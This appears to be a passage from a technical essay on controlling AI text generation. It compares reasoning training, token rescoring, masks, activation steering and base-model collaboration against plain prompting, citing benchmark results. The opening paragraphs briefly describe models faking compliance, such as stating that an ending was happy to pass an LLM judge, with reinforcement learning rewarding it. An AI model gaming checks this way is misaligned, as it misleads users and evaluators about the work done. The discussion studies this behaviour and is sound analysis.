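I wouldn't treat every constraint missing from the summary as superficially met, because a model can properly fulfill a request to mention a green lamp or include a line of dialogue with a detail that no summary would keep. The measure works better for constraints like a happy ending, which a model can fake by adding a sentence saying the ending was happy.

This looks like what text-davinci-002 did when it wrote about humour instead of being funny. If the judge accepts the announcement, reinforcement learning will encourage more of it. Sharma and colleagues suspect that training on synthesised constraints has taught current models to copy, but they didn't train any models to test this. If the writer with three sea stories asks for "no comfort at the end", a model might write a last line stating that there was no comfort, which would probably pass a checklist.

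### Does training for long reasoning help or harm?

Reasoning models learn to reason mostly through rewards for correct mathematics and code. If rewards improve only the behavior they measure, this training might leave a model's ability to follow constraints unchanged, or weaken it.

In *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control*, Fu, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested 23 reasoning models on 420 mathematics problems that carried one to three checkable constraints, such as using no commas. The best model met every constraint in only 50.7 per cent of its answers. They then trained four Qwen models on mathematics. After SFT on long worked solutions and then reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy on mathematics rose from 13.6 to 32.8 per cent, while the share of answers that met every constraint fell from 16.0 to 7.6 per cent.

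The other three models lost at most about two points each, or nine prompts, and all four followed constraints poorly to begin with, so the training results alone are fairly weak evidence of harm. Changing the length of the reasoning gave clearer evidence. A small reasoning model trained further with answers limited to 1,000 tokens met every constraint 19.1 per cent of the time, compared with 14.3 per cent when the limit was 8,000. But its accuracy on mathematics was lower with the shorter limit, at 28.7 per cent compared with 39.8 per cent.

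Long reasoning may make models worse at satisfying constraints because it puts more text between the instruction and the answer. Repeating the constraint at the end of the reasoning raised Qwen3-32B's constraint satisfaction rate from 43.8 to 59.3 per cent, even though this made the reasoning longer. But the share of correct solutions fell from 70.0 to 63.8 per cent.

Asking an ordinary tuned model to think step by step can do more damage to its instruction following. *When Thinking Fails* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025) found that this prompt lowered IFEval scores for 13 of 14 models, with Llama 3 8B falling from 75.2 to 59.0 per cent. The models often planned the content but missed a simple rule, or added a helpful explanation that broke one. Models trained to reason lost much less. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 90.2 per cent with its reasoning mode on and 90.6 with it off. Having it review its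 reasoning and draft answer raised its score to 92.1 per cent.

An average can hide opposite effects on different constraints. Senthil Kumar (2026), in *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts*, ran the same Qwen3 models on IFEval with reasoning on and off. Turning reasoning on lowered the overall score by 0.6 to 3.5 points, but 10 to 20 per cent of prompts changed from pass to fail or the reverse. Scores rose by 5.3 points on average for constraints that involve planning the whole answer, such as overall counts and structure, and fell by 8.5 points for those that depend on an exact local form, which one stray comma can break.

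Some of those reversals would probably happen after any small change, since harmless rewording also changes which prompts a model passes. Senthil Kumar also grouped the constraints after seeing the Qwen results, which makes a clean split more likely. But the same groups showed the same pattern in all four models from another family, Hunyuan, where planning constraints gained 10.6 to 20.1 points and exact-form constraints lost 5.3 to 9.6. Much of the loss on exact form came from answers that changed in length. Among Qwen answers of similar length with reasoning on and off, the loss was only about 2 points.

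Evidence from newer models is also mixed. *SyntaxBench* (2026) found that one Qwen3.6 model, when given a single example, did better without reasoning on tasks of manipulating individual characters. A Gemma 4 model scored about the same with or without reasoning on most tasks.

Results are better when training rewards a model for reasoning about the constraints. *Incentivizing Reasoning for Advanced Instruction-Following of Large Language Models* (2025) found that step-by-step reasoning helped little without such training because it mostly paraphrased the request. The researchers rewarded answers for meeting constraints and kept only reasoning that led to a better answer than the model gave without it. A model with 1.5 billion parameters gained 11.74 per cent across seven benchmarks and performed nearly as well as one with 8 billion.

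*ImpRIF* (2026) reports substantial gains on requests where the model has to work out the constraints, achieved by rewarding the reasoning steps as well as the result. *Beyond the Trade-off* (2025) used reasoning models' own signals as the reward and improved their instruction following without reducing their reasoning performance. The conflict that Fu and colleagues found therefore probably comes from rewarding mathematics alone, and developers can avoid much of it by rewarding instruction following as well.

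Pyatkin and colleagues' experiments support this. They trained base models to reason before answering and rewarded them only for meeting constraints. Llama 3.1 8B reached 54.1 on IFBench, compared with 44.6 for Tülu 3, which uses the same base model but went through SFT and DPO before its targeted training. A base version of Qwen2.5 reached 53.7, compared with 45.9 for the tuned version. That base version scored only 1.1 on AlpacaEval, so a model can become quite good at following unfamiliar constraints while still handling ordinary requests very poorly.

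## When does another control method beat a plain instruction?

An instruction is only text in the prompt, and habits from training can override it. Other control methods act while the model generates text. Some change the probabilities of the next token, some change the internal values that produce those probabilities, and some alternate between two models. Researchers developed several of these methods for base models, and tuned models have made much of that work unnecessary, but a few of the methods still do things that an instruction can't.

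### Rescoring each token

Yang and Klein (2021), in *FUDGE*, trained a small classifier to read an unfinished text and predict whether the finished text would have some property a, such as formality. While the language model writes, the classifier's predictions adjust its probabilities:

P(x_i | x_1 … x_(i−1), a) ∝ P(a | x_1 … x_i) × P(x_i | x_1 … x_(i−1))

Here x_i is a candidate for the next token and x_1 … x_(i−1) is the text so far. The last factor is the language model's probability for the candidate. The factor before it is the classifier's estimate of the probability that the finished text will have the property if the candidate comes next.

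Suppose a model has written "By morning the sea was" and gives "calm" a 60 per cent chance of coming next, "black" 30 per cent and "warm" 10 per cent. The classifier puts the chance of a sad story at 20 per cent after "calm", 70 per cent after "black" and 10 per cent after "warm". Multiplying the two probabilities for each word gives 0.12, 0.21 and 0.01. Dividing each product by their sum raises the probability of "black" from 30 to 62 per cent.

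Because FUDGE's classifier makes predictions about the finished text, it can steer early word choices towards a constraint that applies later. In one test, GPT-2 had to complete couplets from Shakespeare's sonnets with a rhyming ten-syllable line. To rhyme with "fear", it could have written "clear" after seven syllables, but it wrote "pretty" first, so that "clear" fell on the tenth. With FUDGE, 44 per cent of lines had the right metre and rhyme and ended a sentence, compared with 21 per cent for a fine-tuned GPT-2 and none for plain GPT-2. The checking program was evidently strict, since it passed only 45 per cent of Shakespeare's own lines. FUDGE also lowered an automatic grammar score from 0.52 to 0.44.

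Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*, replaced the classifier with two language models, an expert trained on text with the desired property and an anti-expert trained on text with the opposite one:

P_new(x_i) ∝ P(x_i) × ( P⁺(x_i) / P⁻(x_i) )^α

P, P⁺ and P⁻ are the probabilities that the main model, the expert and the anti-expert give the token after the same text, and α is the strength of control. If the expert gives a token twice the probability that the anti-expert does, an α of 3.2 multiplies the main model's probability for that token by about 9 before rescaling.

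A negative α reverses the steering, so Liu and colleagues could test both directions. With experts trained on film reviews, 94.5 per cent of GPT-2's continuations of neutral prompts were positive when they steered it towards positive sentiment, and 3.8 per cent when they steered it towards negative. Steering worked less well on prompts with a strong mood of their own. On prompts that plain GPT-2 had always continued negatively, steering towards positive sentiment made only 36.4 per cent of continuations positive.

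An expert model doesn't need much training text. In toxicity tests, about 41,000 tokens were enough to reduce toxic output substantially. A writer with a novella's worth of prose might have enough to train one, though toxicity is a much cruder property than an author's voice.

### Forbidding tokens

Rescoring only shifts probabilities, while a token mask prevents the model from writing forbidden tokens by setting their probability to zero and rescaling the rest. *Decode-Time Grammars* (2026) points out that this doesn't guarantee that the text will make sense or ever end.

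A mask suits requests such as avoiding the letter "e", leaving out em dashes or producing a valid data format. In Freeburg's tests, GPT-4.1 kept using em dashes despite instructions not to. A mask would have removed them all, though the model might have switched to hyphens. Banning a whole word takes more care, because a model can assemble a word like "blue" from smaller tokens.

Masks work only for rules that a program can check as the model generates each word. Yang and Klein mention Hafez, an earlier poetry system that enforced metre and rhyme this way and could in principle succeed every time. A similar filter could stop Gemini Pro from rhyming verse that is meant to be unrhymed, by forbidding any line ending that rhymes with an earlier one. It couldn't make a story sad, because whether a story is sad doesn't depend on any single word.

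Masking reduces fluency because it blocks a banned word without changing the choices that lead up to it. Suppose a user bans "blue", and the model is about to call the sky "deep" (60 per cent) or "dull" (40 per cent). The probability that "blue" comes next is 95 per cent after "deep" and zero after "dull". The mask doesn't affect the first choice, so 60 per cent of the texts still contain "deep", followed by a continuation that was unlikely without the mask. If the model instead wrote without a mask and the user discarded every text containing "blue", only 7 per cent of the remaining texts would contain "deep" (0.6 × 0.05 = 0.03 for "deep", against 0.4 for "dull").

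*Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) explains that matching the second result requires weighting each token by the chance that a text continuing from it will be valid. FUDGE's classifier estimates this chance, but it makes mistakes, so it can't offer a guarantee.

*The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026) gives the size of the distortion:

q(y) = p(y) / (A_1 × A_2 × … × A_n)

Here p(y) is the original probability of a permitted text y, q(y) is its probability under the mask, and A_t is the share of probability the model placed on permitted tokens at step t. In the example, the probability of the permitted "deep" texts rises from 0.03 to 0.03 / 0.05, or 0.6. The distortion grows when A_t is small at many steps. A ban on the letter "e" should therefore cause more distortion than a ban on em dashes, because it removes common words such as "the", "he" and "were".

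This is a good reason to use an instruction as well as a mask. If the user also asks the model to avoid "blue", the model should lead up to the word less often, and the mask can block the word when it still comes up. *Constrained Decoding* (2026) shows that a format mask has no effect on a model that already follows the format. Asking for a format may do more harm than the mask. *Repair, Not Improvement* (2026) describes earlier work which found that most of the damage from format constraints came from the prompt, though that work included a warning against applying the result to code or tool use.

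### Rescoring compared with prompting

Ashok and Póczos used their benchmark, ConGenBench, to test whether rescoring still helps once a model can follow instructions. The table gives the crowd workers' average ratings out of 10 for the tuned version of Mistral, a model with seven billion parameters. NeuroLogic, a method related to FUDGE, drafts a likely continuation after each candidate token and scores the draft.

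| Task | FUDGE | NeuroLogic | Plain request | Human writer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding toxicity | 7.35 | 7.48 | 7.86 | 7.92 |
| Keeping to world news | 7.14 | 7.21 | 7.89 | 7.84 |
| Sensationalism | 7.18 | 6.93 | 7.20 | 7.24 |
| Excitement | 6.97 | 7.03 | 7.53 | 7.44 |

Plain requests beat both methods on every task, with no work on the wording. Tuning made it possible to control the model by simply asking, but it hardly affected the rescoring methods. FUDGE scored 7.38 for avoiding toxicity on base Mistral and 7.35 on the tuned version.

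It is unclear how reliable these gaps are. Ashok and Póczos give an average standard deviation of 0.43 for the toxicity ratings. If that is the uncertainty in each method's average, the gap of 0.51 between prompting and FUDGE could be due to chance. If it is the spread between individual texts, the uncertainty with 50 prompts is only about 0.06, and chance is very unlikely to explain the gap. The gaps run in the same direction across tasks, so the advantage is probably real. However, "competitive with human performance" means competitive with a single writer. Also, nobody tested rescoring and an instruction together.

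Prompting did much worse on structure. Mistral wrote exactly five words in 12 per cent of attempts and exactly ten in 14 per cent, and it never produced exactly two verbs. NeuroLogic did even worse on word counts but better on some sentence counts. It wrote exactly two sentences in 100 per cent of attempts, against 92 per cent for prompting, a difference of four texts if each task had 50 prompts. For exactly one sentence, prompting succeeded in 88 per cent of attempts and NeuroLogic in 50 per cent.

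Lorandi and Belz (2025), in *A Comparative Study of Controlled Text Generation Systems Using Level-Playing-Field Evaluation Principles*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They ran 12 systems on the same prompts and found that specialised ones beat prompted models. For sentiment and topic, they averaged the results of three classifiers. The prompted model in the table is Llama 2 70B, given a request without examples.

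| Request | Best specialised system | Prompted Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Positive or negative sentiment | 92.6% | 90.7% |
| One of four topics | 84.3% | 55.6% |
| Four given keywords, all included | 100% | 27.6% |
| Sentiment and topic together | 53.9% | 48.4% |

The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. On sentiment, prompting and the best system scored almost the same. The winning systems, Prior CTG and C BART, were fine-tuned for control and don't rescore tokens the way FUDGE does. C BART also builds its text around the keywords. All three topic classifiers were trained on the same collection of news articles, so they may have misjudged on-topic texts that didn't read like news.

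The keyword result is also out of date because it comes from Llama 2, which was released in 2023. Vasileva found in 2026 that models included a single required word 98 per cent of the time. At that rate, they would include all four words about 92 per cent of the time if the words were independent.

Lorandi and Belz also found that scores from the original papers barely predicted the scores in their rerun. DExperts fell the most, from 95.4 to 50.5 per cent on neutral prompts. Half the requests were for positive text and half for negative, so a system that ignored them would score 50. Multi CTG scored 50.1 per cent on sentiment, 24.9 on topic and 12.5 on both together, almost exactly what guessing would give. These two systems probably never received the control signal in the rerun, so their low scores are weak evidence about how well the methods work.

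Specialised systems need much less memory and generate text faster. For sentiment control, Prior CTG needed 6.6 gigabytes of memory and 0.35 seconds per text, compared with 138 gigabytes and 1.9 seconds for Llama 2. Someone who needs a million product blurbs with one fixed property might therefore choose a specialised system, but it makes no sense for a novelist whose requirements change with every scene to train a new one each time.

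### Shifting the model's internal activations

Between reading the prompt and choosing a token, a model computes long lists of numbers called activations, layer by layer. Activation steering adds a fixed list to them:

a_new = a + λv

Here a is the list of activations at one layer, v is a vector that represents a style, and λ sets how strongly v is applied. *When control meets large language models* (2026) describes two ways to find v. The first averages the activations over sentences in the style and contrasts them with the activations for other styles. The second trains a vector until adding it makes the model write in that style.

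This method may appeal to writers because λ works like a dial and they don't have to put the style into words. *DimSteer* (2026) derives such dials from the variation among the model's own responses to a prompt, so writers don't have to name a style first. In principle, the writer with three sea stories could turn them into a vector, although three stories may not be enough to separate her style from her subject.

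*How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (Xu, Xu et al., 2026) compares activation steering with prompting on SteerEval, a benchmark that covers personality, sentiment and language features. Its requests come at three levels of detail. For sentiment, the first-level request is for enthusiasm, the second for celebratory emphasis and the third for the word "hooray".

An LLM judge rated each answer from 0 to 4 on the requested property, on following the user's question and on fluency. The researchers combined the ratings with a harmonic mean, which is low if any rating is low. The table shows the average results for Gemma 2 9B over the three subject areas. DiffMean builds its vector from the difference between average activations, and RePS trains one on pairs of good and bad answers.

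| Method | Level 1 (what to express) | Level 2 (how) | Level 3 (exact wording) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 1.19 | 1.18 | 0.07 |
| Prompt | 2.96 | 3.21 | 3.12 |
| Prompt with three pairs of examples | 3.02 | 3.22 | 3.12 |
| DiffMean | 3.00 | 2.85 | 0.09 |
| RePS | 3.02 | 2.72 | 1.92 |

Across all three levels, prompting scored 3.10 without examples and 3.12 with them, compared with 2.56 for RePS and 1.98 for DiffMean. The paper's text gives somewhat lower figures for activation steering at the first and third levels (2.94 and 1.72 for RePS, for example) than its results table does, but the pattern is the same.

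The abstract's conclusion that control often degrades as requests become finer holds in these results for activation steering but not for prompting. At the third level, DiffMean did no better than the unsteered model. A prompt can name the word "hooray", but a vector has to push the model towards that one rare word without disturbing everything else.

At the first level, steering and prompting tied on Gemma, but prompts with examples beat RePS by 0.29 points on Qwen 2.5 7B and 0.46 on Llama 3.1 8B. Raising λ strengthened the requested property, but past a certain point the models wrote less fluently and followed the question less well. All three models were small, and Xu and colleagues tested only one property at a time.

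Newer steering methods may narrow the gap with prompting. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, found that a prompt affects some tokens strongly and others hardly at all, unlike popular steering methods. They trained a steering method to imitate this pattern, and it compared favourably with prompting on two benchmarks. *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) reports that steering only the first one or few tokens often keeps much of the control while doing less damage to general ability. Its review of earlier work still treats prompting as a strong baseline.

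### Letting a base model write some of the words

The methods so far push a text towards a named property. Users may instead want more variety, such as a different story each time. A base model's outputs are more varied than a tuned model's, but they are often badly written. In a preliminary test with ten answers per prompt, base Llama 3 8B gave 8.1 answers with different meanings on average, compared with 2.6 for its tuned version. However, a reward model scored the base answers at 1.28 and the tuned ones at 7.62.

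Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration*, combined the two models in a method called BACo. In its best version, a program chooses which model writes each token:

- If the tuned model's likeliest token is punctuation or formatting, the tuned model writes it.
- Otherwise, if the base model's likeliest token has a probability below a threshold, the base model writes.
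- In all other cases, the tuned model writes.

When the top probability is low, many continuations are plausible, so variety should do little harm. The user can adjust the threshold, and raising it lets the base model write more of the text. If it is set too far towards variety, the system tends to stop early and leave the text unfinished.

BACo improved a combined measure of variety and quality by 21.3 per cent over the best competing method that needs no training. On one set of prompts, four expert annotators rated the quality of its answers at 4.04 out of 5, against 2.83 for the tuned model's, and judged its answers more creative for 79.6 per cent of the prompts. The lead was smaller on a set of real chatbot requests, where they rated quality at 3.83 against 3.44 and judged BACo's answers more creative for 61.8 per cent of the requests.

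The lead in quality is surprising because a reward model scored the two sets of answers almost equally, at 5.85 for BACo and 5.93 for the tuned model. The tuned model's score was also well below the 7.62 it received in the preliminary test. The two tests didn't use all the same prompts, but the annotators may not have seen the best answers the tuned model can produce.

BACo has to run two models, and developers don't always release the base version. *CreativeInstruct* trains a single model to do both jobs. The researchers used BACo to write 12,000 answers, put special markers around the parts that came from the base model, and fine-tuned instruction-tuned models on the result. The trained model then inserts the markers itself and changes its style between them. People often found its stories more creative than ordinary tuned output.

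When asked for a story about the only person who remembers yesterday, the ordinary tuned Llama 3.1 8B began three stories with "I woke up to an eerie silence". The retrained version opened each of its three stories differently. Retraining also raised the share of unique names across all the stories written for a prompt from 18 to 37 per cent. An LLM judge's estimate of how much events differed between stories, where 0 means no difference, rose from 0.366 to 0.545.

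In the same tests, BACo did much worse than in its own paper. For two of the four models, its plots were less varied than those of the ordinary tuned model. However, it was run at only one fixed setting, and a different threshold might have helped.

More variety can mean less control. LLM ratings of relevance fell for all five models that *CreativeInstruct* retrained, by 0.34 to 0.75 points on a five-point scale. The human raters disagreed about quality, so their ratings don't show whether the stories were better overall. Neither method makes a story bleaker or plainer on request. They are most useful for producing a range of drafts, so that a writer can choose one and revise it with ordinary instructions.

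### Choosing a method

Most of these methods need access that an ordinary chat window doesn't give. Masks and rescoring need the model's token probabilities, activation steering needs the model itself, and BACo needs its base version too. People without that access can usually only write a clearer instruction or add a few examples. The table also includes two methods from earlier sections, countdown prompts and fine-tuning on an author's books.

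| What the user wants | Method to try | Evidence | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A broad tone, mood or topic | Plain instruction | Beat rescoring in tests by Ashok and Póczos, and activation steering overall on SteerEval | Strong defaults can override it |
| No use of a letter or symbol, or a valid format | Instruction plus token mask | Guaranteed if the mask is correct | Awkward wording when the mask removes likely tokens |
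| Strict metre and rhyme | Word-by-word filter or FUDGE | FUDGE raised GPT-2's success from 0 to 44 per cent; no test against current models | Pronunciation data or trained classifiers |
| An exact length | Free draft, then a countdown prompt | Large gains for GPT-4.1 | Extra text, and failures on some models |
| An adjustable amount of one broad trait | Activation steering | Level with prompting on one of three small models | Less fluency at high strength |
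| More varied drafts | BACo or *CreativeInstruct* | Human raters found both more creative than tuned models | A second model or retraining, and some loss of relevance |
| A particular author's voice | Fine-tuning on the author's books | Expert writers preferred its style to human imitations | Far more text than most people have |
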